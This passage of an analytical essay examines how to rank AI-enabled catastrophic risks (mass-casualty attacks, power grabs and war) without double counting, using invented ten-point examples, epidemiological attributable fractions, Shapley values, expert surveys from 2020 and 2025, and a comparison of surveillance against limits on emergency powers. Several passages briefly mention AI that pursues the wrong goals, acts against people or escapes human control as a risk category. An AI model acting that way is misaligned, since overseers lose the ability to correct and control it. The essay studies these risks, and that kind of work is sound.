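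The size of the effect also depends on how many attackers it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people would use a black-ball weapon if they had it. Suppose devastating civilisation could take from 1 to 10,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 1,000 attackers would be enough is then 75%. If repression doubled their number to 2,000, the chance would rise to about 83%, and if kinder government halved it to 500, the chance would fall to about 67%.

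Bostrom uses similar reasoning to estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, Ćirković's vicious circle would do limited harm. Motives matter more while a weapon is still hard to make, because only a few specialists could use it, and whether an attack happens could depend on whether one of them is embittered.

### Demands for control over AI models in 2026

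Governments can seek more control over AI before an attack. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of whether they should. It showed that leading AI models pose serious risks to computer security, with possible consequences for banks, infrastructure and national security. In June, Amodei concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for binding regulation.

Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, including in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, but they don't let officials decide which models the public may use. The Trump administration issued an executive order on AI, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

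Anthropic's proposal went further than the executive order. Outside experts, who could be private organisations authorised by the government, would have to test the most powerful models. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the model posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government's power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

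The power to block AI models is central control over a product, which is very different from surveillance of a population. Aviation regulators have grounded many aircraft without raising fears of dictatorship. But blocking AI models would give a government influence over companies that citizens, journalists and opposition parties may come to depend on. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse of such a power, and Amodei asks in his proposal for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

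Power grabs are not among the four dangers that would justify blocking a model. Amodei addresses them in separate proposals, which would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. Congress could therefore adopt the measures against attacks without those against abuse of power. It probably would after a real attack, because frightened voters would be demanding protection from attacks and few would be asking for limits on the government.

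Amodei also expects that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. His position would then be closer to Bostrom's, because he would accept more control as the danger grows.

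## When does overlap make a ranking count the same risk twice?

If a terrorist attack can help a government become a dictatorship, and a new dictatorship can frighten a rival into war, some catastrophes belong under more than one heading. It is fine to count them under each heading, as long as the totals aren't then added together. A hospital can correctly report that 50 of its patients have diabetes and 60 have heart disease, even if 30 have both. But adding those figures would suggest that 110 patients have at least one of the two diseases, when only 80 do.

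Overlap can distort a ranking of risks in two ways. Adding up categories that share some causal chains is *double counting*. Comparing scores that follow different sorting rules can also mislead, even if nobody adds them up.

### Ten points of risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe involving obedient AI this century, and call each percentage point one point of risk. Suppose also that all the catastrophes are equally bad and that six causal chains make up the whole risk. The numbers for each chain are invented.

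| Causal chain | Points |
|---|---|
| Attack alone | 2 |
| Power grab alone | 1 |
| War alone | 2 |
| Attack, then power grab | 2 |
| Power grab, then war | 2 |
| Attack, then power grab, then war | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** |

The chains are separate, so each possible catastrophe belongs in exactly one row and the rows can be added without counting any risk twice. In the longer chains, every event is necessary for the catastrophe. When an attack leads to a power grab, for instance, the attack kills too few people to be a catastrophe by itself, but the government could not have seized lasting power without it. When a power grab leads to war, a frightened rival attacks a new ruler who would otherwise have fallen within a few years.

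The scores for the three risks depend on the sorting rule.

| Sorting rule | Attack | Power grab | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Final event | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Any involvement | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |

Attacks rank first under one rule, war under another and power grabs under the third, so three analysts could agree about every chain and still publish three different rankings. Power grabs are involved in 6 points of risk but score only 3 under each of the first two rules. Sorting by first cause gives the other 3 points to attacks, which began those chains, and sorting by final event gives the other 3 to war, which ended them.

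Sorting by first cause or by final event puts each chain in one category, so the scores add up to the true total. Sorting by any involvement counts a chain with two events twice and a chain with three events three times. To get from 16 back to 10, we subtract the points each pair of risks shares: 3 for attacks and power grabs, 3 for power grabs and wars, and 1 for attacks and wars. The three-event chain was counted three times and these 7 points subtract it three times, so we add its 1 point back, which gives 16 − 7 + 1 = 10.

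Even sorting by final event prevents double counting only if each chain has a single final event. A war might kill most of humanity and leave the survivors under a permanent dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, which describe whether people survive, whether civilisation keeps working and whether humans still have a meaningful say. One future can go wrong in several of these ways, so adding the endpoints' probabilities could also count it twice. The paper therefore also defines an aggregate event.

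### When the scores follow different rules

A published comparison may draw on specialists who each use the counting rule that suits their own subject. A biosecurity researcher might ask how much catastrophe begins with an attack, and answer 5. A scholar of war might ask how much ends in war, and also answer 5. Someone who studies coups might count only power grabs that happen without an attack or a war, and answer 1. All three answers are correct, but together they make power grabs look like a minor problem, even though power grabs are involved in more of the risk than attacks or wars are.

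A ranking can count a risk twice and still have the correct total. Suppose we sort attacks by first cause (5), power grabs by final event (3) and wars by first cause (2). The scores add up to 10, the correct total, but we have counted the chain from attack to power grab twice and left out the chain from power grab to war. The errors cancel only because both chains are worth 2 points.

People sometimes count only the risk that other categories leave out. In a comment on *how bad could a war get*, a forum post about how deadly wars could become, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours explained that she had been thinking of the "leftover" risk from conflict. AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons had their own entries on the organisation's website, so the entry on war could cover what remained. That is a sensible way to divide topics between web pages. But if every category in the example counted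 only its leftovers, the scores would be 2 for attacks, 1 for power grabs and 2 for war, for a total of 5, which leaves out half the risk.

According to the reply to Koehler, better relations between the United States and China would make both conventional war and war with weapons of mass destruction less likely, so it is hard to separate the two when deciding what work to support.

A ranking's rule for sorting overlapping risks may also be unclear. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He put a separate category of other human-caused dangers, including dystopian scenarios, at about 1 in 50. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what the AI figure covers. It might include AI that faithfully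 serves a power-hungry group, or AI that destabilises nuclear strategy, or neither.

A dictatorship built on obedient AI could therefore belong under the 1 in 10 or the 1 in 50. Ord may also have left it out of the AI estimate. In an interview, he explained that figure by multiplying a 50% chance that we build something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that we then lose control of the future, which sounds more like rogue AI than a human dictator. Anyone who adds an estimate for AI-enabled coups to Ord's total has to guess whether he already counted them.

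### What would happen without one of the risks?

Ord's own work offers a way to avoid choosing a first cause or a final event. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the 80,000 Hours podcast episode that contains the interview, he imagines pressing a button that guarantees there will be no war between great powers for a century. How far would the total risk fall? The answer is the contribution of great power war as a risk factor. More generally, a factor's contribution is

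*the chance of catastrophe with the factor at its present level − the chance with the factor at its lowest level.*

Ord guesses that removing great power war would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at 1 in 6, war contributes about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the 1 in 1,000 he gives for nuclear war, because a great power war could also lead states to develop worse bioweapons or make it harder for them to cooperate on AI.

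Adding the 1 in 60 to Ord's figures for pandemics and AI would count much of it twice, because those figures already include it. Ord doesn't do this, but he does think it fair to compare a risk factor's contribution with that of a particular risk. The comparison is fair if both figures are answers to the question about the button. An estimate for engineered pandemics that left out the wars and dictatorships they might cause would be too low for this comparison.

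In the 10-point example, removing attacks would lower the risk by 5, removing power grabs by 6 and removing war by 5. These figures match the scores for any involvement, because preventing any one event in a chain prevents the catastrophe. They add up to 16 rather than 10 because each chain is counted once for every kind of event in it. If power grabs have already been removed, removing attacks lowers the risk by only 2, because the only attacks that still lead to catastrophe are those that do so alone. Ord says that a second button for removing a risk "won't do what it says on the tin".

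His definition also includes risk that counting involvement misses. Suppose that 1 of the 2 points for war alone comes from governments that attack because they fear a rival will seize power over everyone. These wars involve no power grab, but they would not happen if power grabs were impossible and everyone knew it, so removing power grabs would lower the risk by 7 points instead of 6. Something similar may have happened in the twentieth century. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on Ord's book, quotes his view that the threat of great power war drove most of that century's existential risk. Much of that danger came from the possibility of a war between nuclear powers, which never took place.

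### How much the overlap matters

Overlap is a serious problem only if the risks are closely linked. Ord is sceptical of stories in which two separate disasters combine to destroy humanity. If two unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both happening is 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the chances of a catastrophic attack, power grab and war were 5%, 6% and 5%, and the three were independent. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.95, or about 15.2%. Adding the three figures gives 16%, which is less than a percentage point too high, and hardly anyone estimates these risks that precisely. In the main example, the same sum is 6 points too high because half of the risk comes from chains in which one event leads to another.

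Past emergencies and wars give some reason to believe in such links, but we can't tell from them how strong the links would be with powerful AI. Someone who thinks attacks rarely lead to dictatorship can add the two risks together with little double counting, but anyone who shares Amodei's fear that they often do would count much of the same risk twice.

### What epidemiologists do about it

Researchers who study the causes of disease face the same problem but have better data. The *attributable fraction* for smoking is the share of cases that would disappear if smoking fell to a baseline level, usually zero. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines it as the result of the same subtraction that Ord uses, divided by the total risk. In the 10-point example, the fractions are 50% for attacks, 60% for power grabs and 50% for war.

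Fractions from real data can also add up to more than 100%. A global study discussed in Lee and Wu (2023), *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, even before counting deaths from other causes. If a man developed cancer only because he both smoked and drank, his death counts fully under each.

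According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, researchers disagree about whether the fractions of cases attributed to different risk factors can acceptably add up to more than 100%. Rowe, Powell and Flegal (2004) accept such totals because several risk factors can contribute to the same case. On this view, each fraction is a correct answer to a separate question, and the mistake is to treat the fractions as shares of a single total.

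Some causes of disease act through other causes, much as an attack may lead to catastrophe through a power grab. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease, which smoking, inactivity and poor diet cause partly by raising cholesterol and blood pressure. According to the paper, a disease with several causes offers several opportunities for prevention.

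Double counting can occur even when the total is below 100%. Lee and Wu also studied oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, many of whom chew betel quid, a stimulant made from areca nut.

| Cause of death from oral cancer | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Smoking, without betel quid playing a part | 19.7% |
| Betel quid, without smoking playing a part | 18.5% |
| Smoking and betel quid together | 27.1% |
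| Neither | 34.7% |

Ending smoking would prevent 46.8% of the deaths, and ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6%. Ending both would prevent only 65.3%, less than the sum of 92.4%, because the sum double-counts the deaths that needed both habits. This error is easy to miss because the sum is below 100%.

Lee and Wu solve this by giving joint causes their own rows, as the list of six chains does in the 10-point example. This avoids double counting and keeps all the information, but it needs much more data, and the number of rows grows quickly. Five causes of oesophageal cancer produce 31 combinations, even ignoring the order in which they act. Lee and Wu admit that the assumptions behind their method are hard to check, even for a disease that kills many people every year. For catastrophes that have never happened, people would have to fill in the rows using their judgement.

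### Dividing each chain equally

People who want a single score for each risk could divide the shared chains among the risks. The best-known method is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the Shapley value for measuring how much good several organisations do when they work together. The usual measure subtracts the value of the world without an organisation from its value with it, which is the same comparison as Ord's button. By this measure, if a project needed two charities, each can claim all the credit.

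To find each risk's Shapley value, we imagine removing the risks one at a time, in every possible order, and note how far the total falls at each step.

| Order of removal | Fall from removing attacks | Fall from removing power grabs | Fall from removing war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, power grab, war | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Attack, war, power grab | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Power grab, attack, war | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Power grab, war, attack | 2 | 6 | 2 |
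| War, attack, power grab | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| War, power grab, attack | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3.33** | **3.33** | **3.33** |

All three risks get the same score, so there is no longer a ranking. A quicker way to get the same result is to divide each chain's points equally among its events, since every event in a chain is necessary. Attacks get 2 points for the chain they cause alone, 1 point for their half of the chain they share with power grabs, and a third of a point for the chain that includes all three risks.

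The top row of the table gives the same scores as scoring by first cause, and the last order gives the same scores as scoring by final event, so choosing either rule means choosing an order of removal. Epidemiologists sometimes choose an order deliberately. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide a total according to the sequence in which the causes act, which is reasonable if the sequence is known. The Shapley value avoids the choice by giving every order equal weight.

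Sempere lists other attractive properties of the Shapley value: the shares always add up to the total, two causes that play the same role get the same share, and a cause that makes no difference gets nothing. But these properties don't guarantee that the result is useful. Shapley values are also popular for explaining which inputs led an AI model to its answer, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) report in *The Explanation Game* that the scores in current use can mislead their users. They propose defining the scores differently while still using the Shapley value.

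The definition matters just as much for catastrophes. The tie in the example depends on the assumption that every event in a chain is necessary for the catastrophe. Suppose instead that any one of the events would be a catastrophe by itself. If an attack kills a billion people and a dictatorship follows, preventing the dictatorship would still leave a billion dead, so only preventing the attack would avert catastrophe. If all the longer chains work like this, the Shapley values are 5 for attacks, 3 for power grabs and 2 for war, the same as if we had sorted by first cause. Ord's button gives the same three figures, so its total no longer exceeds 10.

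The result also depends on how finely we divide the causes, even when the risks themselves stay the same. Suppose that an attack leads to a power grab only if the government first declares a state of emergency, and that we list the emergency as a separate cause. The chain from attack to power grab then has three necessary causes, and the longest chain has four. Attacks and power grabs fall to 2.92 points each, the emergency gets 0.92, and war comes first with 3.25.

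An equal split can also be a poor guide to action. Assigning half of the shared deaths from oral cancer to betel quid would give it a share of about 32%, but a programme that ended betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths. A health minister who judged the programme by the 32% figure would underestimate its benefit by nearly a third. In the 10-point example, the three risks have equal scores, but removing power grabs would avert 6 points of risk, while removing either of the others would avert only 5.

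The Shapley value is better suited to Sempere's purpose, which was to divide credit. If one organisation eliminates attacks and another eliminates power grabs, they could claim to have averted 5 and 6 points, but that adds up to 11, which is more than the entire risk. Together they have averted 8, because the only remaining risk is from war that involves neither attacks nor power grabs. The Shapley value is a reasonable way for donors to share out the credit for those 8 points.

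### Can we just avoid adding the scores?

Someone who ranks the risks by involvement might reply that the ranking double counts only if people add its figures, which they don't need to do. Power grabs are involved in 6 points of risk, and attacks and wars in 5 each. These figures are all correct and follow the same rule. If every event is necessary for the outcomes it is involved in, they also show which risk to remove if we could remove only one.

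This reply is correct, and it defends many rankings against the charge of incoherence. But people often add scores without noticing. The notes on *The Precipice* quote Ord's suggestion that, if no risk is known to be easier to reduce than another, the world should allocate resources to each "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". A funder who applied this advice to the involvement scores would give power grabs 6/16 of the budget, where 16 is the sum of scores that were not meant to be added. Attacks would get 31% of the budget under this rule, compared with 50% if the funder sorted by first cause and 20% if the funder sorted by final event.

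Working down the ranking from the top can also lead a government to choose the wrong two risks to eliminate. Eliminating power grabs, which rank first, and either of the other risks would avert 8 points. Eliminating attacks and war would avert 9, because the only chain left would be a power grab alone, which is worth 1 point.

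## What do expert surveys of AI risk show about the overlap?

Expert surveys suggest that the three risks overlap, but no survey seems to have measured by how much. In the 10-point example, we knew exactly how much risk came from each causal chain because we made up the numbers. For the real risks, the closest thing we have to data is the judgement of people who study them.

In a 2020 survey, researchers divided one total among several scenarios, so they could not count a catastrophe twice. But they had to decide for themselves which scenario it belonged to. In a 2025 survey, experts rated each risk separately, so the same catastrophe could raise the scores of several risks.

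### Dividing one total among scenarios

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. Three scenarios involved AI that pursued the wrong goals, and the other two were war and misuse. A sixth option covered everything else.

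The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". (The medians add up to less than 100% because a median doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are.) Respondents did not generally think the scenarios were equally likely, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave two or more scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

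Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did more than most authors to separate war from misuse. They defined war as a conflict between humans that AI had made worse, and that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI. They defined misuse as any intentional misuse of AI, except in a war that would not have happened without AI. So if a state started a preventive war over a rival's AI and released an AI-designed plague, the catastrophe counted only as war.

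Even with the exception, some scenarios count as both war and misuse. Suppose two states go to war over an old border dispute, and one of them releases an AI-designed plague that kills everyone. This fits the definition of war because AI turned an ordinary war into an existential catastrophe. It also fits the definition of misuse, because the war would have happened anyway and so the exception doesn't apply. The three researchers later acknowledged that the survey had limitations, and singled out whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive.

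The survey had no separate scenario for power concentration. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the full, unpublished results, says misuse includes a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. But respondents saw a definition that mentioned only intentional misuse. Someone worried about billionaires who grew rich lawfully might reasonably have chosen "other", so the results don't measure how much these researchers feared power concentration.

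Respondents who worked on policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those who worked on the technology were somewhat more concerned about technical failures. Astral Codex Ten estimates the difference from the graphs as roughly 10% versus 15%. The medians are so close that a panel with more policy specialists could easily have ranked the risks differently.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates GPT-4 by more than two years, and its respondents were forecasting a technology they had hardly seen.

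### Rating each risk separately

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

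The survey covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository, but each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risk, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

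These are the averages for the three categories closest to misuse, power concentration and war.

| Category | Experts in this field | Chance of catastrophe without added mitigation | 95% confidence interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

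The study gives little reason to be confident about the order of the three risks. Without added mitigation, each average lies inside the confidence intervals of the other two. Average severity on a 1-to-5 scale was 3.49 for both weapons and competition, and 3.47 for power centralisation.

The confidence intervals reflect how much the experts' answers varied, and the whole panel could still be wrong. Saeri and colleagues note that they chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Such specialists may be unusually worried about their own subjects, and those who volunteer for a survey like this may be even more worried.

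All 272 experts also saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%. An advantage of this comparison is that the same people considered both risks, but the question, like the 2023 survey of AI experts, did not separate likelihood from severity.

### What counted as a catastrophe

In the 2020 survey, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. In the Delphi study, it counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", or a total surveillance state. The 21% and 18% therefore can't be compared with the 2020 percentages or with Ord's estimates of existential risk.

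Counting financial losses especially affects the 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. On that reasoning, a catastrophe in this category might consist of many ordinary crimes in which nobody dies, so the 21% is not a forecast of mass-casualty attacks alone.

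The figure for power centralisation has a similar problem, because the category also covers the "unfair distribution of benefits". One expert supported a rating by noting that the ten largest companies, by then mostly AI companies, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American firms. That concentration of wealth might lead to unchecked power, but it is very different from a coup. The breakdown of a country's democratic institutions, followed by an authoritarian takeover, counted only as "severe", one level below catastrophic. A successful coup could therefore be rated below catastrophic unless it killed many people, cost a lot of money or spread.

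"Authoritarian lock-in" counted as catastrophic for every risk that might lead to it. If terrorists used AI to attack several cities and the response ended in a permanent global dictatorship, the instructions would allow an expert on weapons to include the dictatorship in the 21% and an expert on power to include it in the 18%.

### How the experts sorted the same events

Saeri and colleagues chose the 24 subdomains partly because they were designed to be mutually exclusive, but acknowledge that some overlap in practice. For example, the weapons category overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which had the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%.

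They also say that the weapons category covers both states' autonomous weapons programmes and lone actors who misuse ordinary AI tools. It therefore combines mass-casualty attacks with much of what people fear from war and coups. An expert who expected a president to seize power with a drone army could have counted this under weapons, power centralisation or both. Government use of AI to watch citizens fell under a separate category, for disinformation, surveillance and influence.

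The survey had no category for war between states. The closest category, competitive dynamics, mainly covers the rushed release of unsafe AI, so an expert who followed its definition strictly would have left out a preventive war.

The study includes a selection of the experts' written comments, and some show that its ranking combines scores based on different sorting rules. One expert changed the scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that quite severe harms "can be traced back" to it, such as disasters caused by developers cutting corners on safety. This is close to sorting by first cause. Another gave AI's lack of transparency a low score because other categories already covered the harms that might follow from it, which is closer to sorting by final event.

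Experts mentioned the war in Ukraine in comments on three different risks. One cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones as evidence about dangerous capabilities. Another, commenting on disinformation, cited deaths from AI-driven disinformation in Russia and Ukraine. A third, commenting on the loss of a shared sense of reality, mentioned that the war had probably cost a trillion dollars. The drone casualties and the disinformation deaths may be separate harms, but the cost of the whole war includes much of the damage from both. A few comments can't show how common such overlap was across the panel.

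### How much the overlap could hide

If the averages of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation are correct, the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens is between 21% and 39%. It equals the sum of the two averages minus the chance that both catastrophes happen. It is 39% if they never occur together, and 21% if catastrophic power centralisation never happens without a catastrophic attack. If the two are independent, it is 1 − 0.79 × 0.82, or about 35%.

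The total could thus be nearly twice as high under one assumption as under another, even with the same two published figures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities, but they think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. If these two outcomes tend to happen together, the total is between 21% and 35%. But a ruler with complete surveillance might catch terrorists before they strike, as Bostrom hopes, and if that effect were strong enough, the total would be above 35%.

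This calculation is only an illustration, because different experts rated the two risks. Even with a single panel, multiplying the averages could mislead. If half the experts gave the risks 42% and 36%, and the other half gave both zero, the averages would still be 21% and 18%. If the first half thought the risks were independent, they would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 63%. The panel's average would then be about 31%, not the 35% calculated from the average ratings.

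The same problem is much larger for the whole list. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, begins with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much these risks overlap. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, it would be about 85%, but if they were 18 descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 10%. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe from this finding.

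Overlap could also change which risk ranks first. Suppose that 5 of the 21 percentage points for weapons come from catastrophes that the experts on power also counted. If we count these only under power centralisation, weapons fall to 16% and power centralisation leads with 18%. Counted this way, any overlap of more than 3 points would reverse the order, but nobody knows whether the real overlap is that large.

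### Questions the surveys did not ask

Neither survey assumed that AI would obey people. In the 2020 survey, the median respondent assigned half of the total probability to the three scenarios in which AI pursued the wrong goals. The Delphi study has a separate category for such AI, but its category for dangerous capabilities covers both harm from malicious people and harm from AI that acts against people.

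Removing those categories would not solve the problem, because the experts rated weapons and power centralisation for a world in which AI might disobey. They might have answered differently for a world in which it reliably obeyed. If would-be dictators hold back partly because they don't trust the AI, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, the 18% for power centralisation might be too low for obedient AI. The study also covers only the years to 2030, and AI may not become both powerful and reliably obedient by then.

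No published survey seems to assume obedient AI or to ask how likely one of the three risks would be if another had already happened. Forecasters do make *conditional forecasts*, which estimate the chance of one event if another occurs, but these forecasts cover other topics.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that risk would change if AI language models reached certain abilities, or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The forecasts cover what might lead to an epidemic, not what a government might do after one.

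The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer, because it covers several of the relevant dangers in one survey. In May and June 2026, forecasters gave separate estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI, for losses from cybercrime, and for the chance that any of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. Many of the questions were conditional on how fast AI would progress, but not on one of the other dangers having already occurred.

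The forecasting group Samotsvety has estimated the chances of many events that might lead to an existential catastrophe. In Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster broke the risk of a third world war into steps. The forecaster started with existing forecasts of about 10% each for a war between the United States and China by 2035 and for a war between Russia and NATO, then considered the chance that such a war would grow into a world war. The same method would suit a chain in which an attack leads to emergency powers and then to dictatorship.

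A forecaster in the group also worried that probabilities become unreliable when the categories are imperfect or incomplete. Despite an effort to list everything that could plausibly go wrong, the group gave one of its highest probabilities to catastrophes not on the list. "Other" was also the most popular answer in 2020.

Asking experts one conditional question would make the Delphi figures much more informative. Suppose they gave a 40% chance of catastrophic power centralisation if a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks happened. The chance of both would then be 0.4 × 21%, or 8.4%, and the chance of at least one would be 30.6%, rather than anywhere from 21% to 39%.

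That answer would still not show whether attacks lead to dictatorship. Rapid progress in AI could make both more likely, by giving terrorists better weapons and presidents more obedient armies, even if neither affected the other. The two catastrophes would then often occur together, but preventing the attacks would not prevent the dictatorships. To find the causal link, researchers would have to ask experts Ord's question about the button, which is how much less likely a dictatorship would be if nobody could carry out a mass-casualty attack.

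## Is it better to rank risks, or ways of reducing them?

Ranking ways of reducing risk is usually more useful for deciding what to do than ranking the risks themselves. Ord's imaginary button removes one risk completely, but real measures remove only part of a risk and often affect other risks. A surveillance system that catches terrorists could also help a president find opponents. Someone who asks only how dangerous terrorism is will miss that second effect.

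Ranking measures is harder than ranking risks, though. It requires some idea of how attacks, power grabs and wars affect one another, and it can only include measures that someone has already thought of.

### The case for separate categories

Separate categories are useful because each risk involves different actors and calls for different expertise. A virologist can help DNA companies recognise a dangerous order, and a constitutional lawyer can draft limits on what a president may do in an emergency, but neither could easily do the other's job. Screening DNA orders does little to prevent a coup, because a president who controls the army can seize power without a pathogen.

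Governments already assess risks one by one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart by likelihood and impact. Such a chart helps officials compare threats, but it doesn't help them find a measure that would reduce two of them at once.

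Shah and colleagues, who group risks by remedy, leave open whether some combinations of risks need remedies of their own. A limit on emergency powers is one such remedy. It doesn't prevent attacks or stop a president who stages a coup without using an attack as a pretext, so specialists in either attacks or coups could easily overlook it.

Ranking categories of risk also draws attention to problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and a high rank is a reason to look for new measures. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to tell how solvable AI-enabled power concentration is, because so few people have tried to solve it. A list of proven measures would contain hardly any against it, so a funder who looked only at that list might conclude that the problem wasn't worth funding.

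These are good reasons to divide research by category, but weaker reasons to judge a measure by its effect on one category alone.

### Scoring measures by their total effect

Suppose the government in the 10-point example, where six causal chains make up all the risk, can adopt one of two measures. The first is central surveillance that halves the number of attacks. Attacks are involved in 5 points of risk, so this removes 2.5 points. But the system also makes it easier for a future leader to seize power, which adds 1.5 points, so total risk falls by 1 point.

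The second measure is a law that ends emergency powers after 60 days unless a large majority of parliament renews them. It halves the risk from the chains in which an attack leads to a power grab, though it doesn't prevent any attacks. Those chains account for 3 points, so the law removes 1.5.

| Causal chain | Points now | With surveillance | With limits on emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 2 | 1 | 2 |
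| Power grab alone | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| War alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack, then power grab | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Power grab, then war | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack, then power grab, then war | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** | **8.5** |

The law is the better choice, but it doesn't belong to any single category. A counterterrorism agency would prefer surveillance, which prevents half of all attacks, to a law that prevents none. A researcher who studied only coups that happen without an attack would also see no benefit from the law. If we sort risks by first cause, the law's whole benefit counts as reducing the risk from attacks, even though it doesn't prevent any attacks.

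Different assumptions could reverse the order. Surveillance would be the better measure if it added less than 1 point of power-grab risk, perhaps because independent judges had to approve every search. It would also be better if passing the law took twice as much effort as building the surveillance system. Surveillance would then reduce risk by 1 point per unit of effort, and the law by only 0.75.

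Ranking measures doesn't eliminate double counting either. The two measures save 1 and 1.5 points separately, but only 1.75 together, because surveillance has already prevented half of the attacks that might have led to emergency rule. But if the law also stopped leaders from abusing the surveillance system, the two together could save as much as 3.25 points. After adopting one measure, the government would have to recalculate the value of the other.

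*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. More than 60% agreed that three measures would help against all four: reporting safety incidents, having outsiders audit a model before its release, and assessing its risks before release.

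Agreement that a measure would help depended more on the type of risk for some measures than for others. For filtering dangerous requests and answers, it ranged from 51% to 84% across the four risks, while for protecting whistleblowers it ranged only from 66% to 75%. This gives some support to both ranking risks and ranking measures, since a few measures seem to help with almost every risk and others are more specialised.

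However, the survey can't be used to rank measures against misuse, power concentration and war. It didn't cover war, and experts' agreement that a measure works doesn't show how much risk it removes. Because Uuk and colleagues asked whether measures would reduce each risk, a useless measure and a harmful one could both get low scores. The experts also had to assume that regulators were competent, which is optimistic if the danger is a government that wants to seize power.

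### Modelling the three risks as one system

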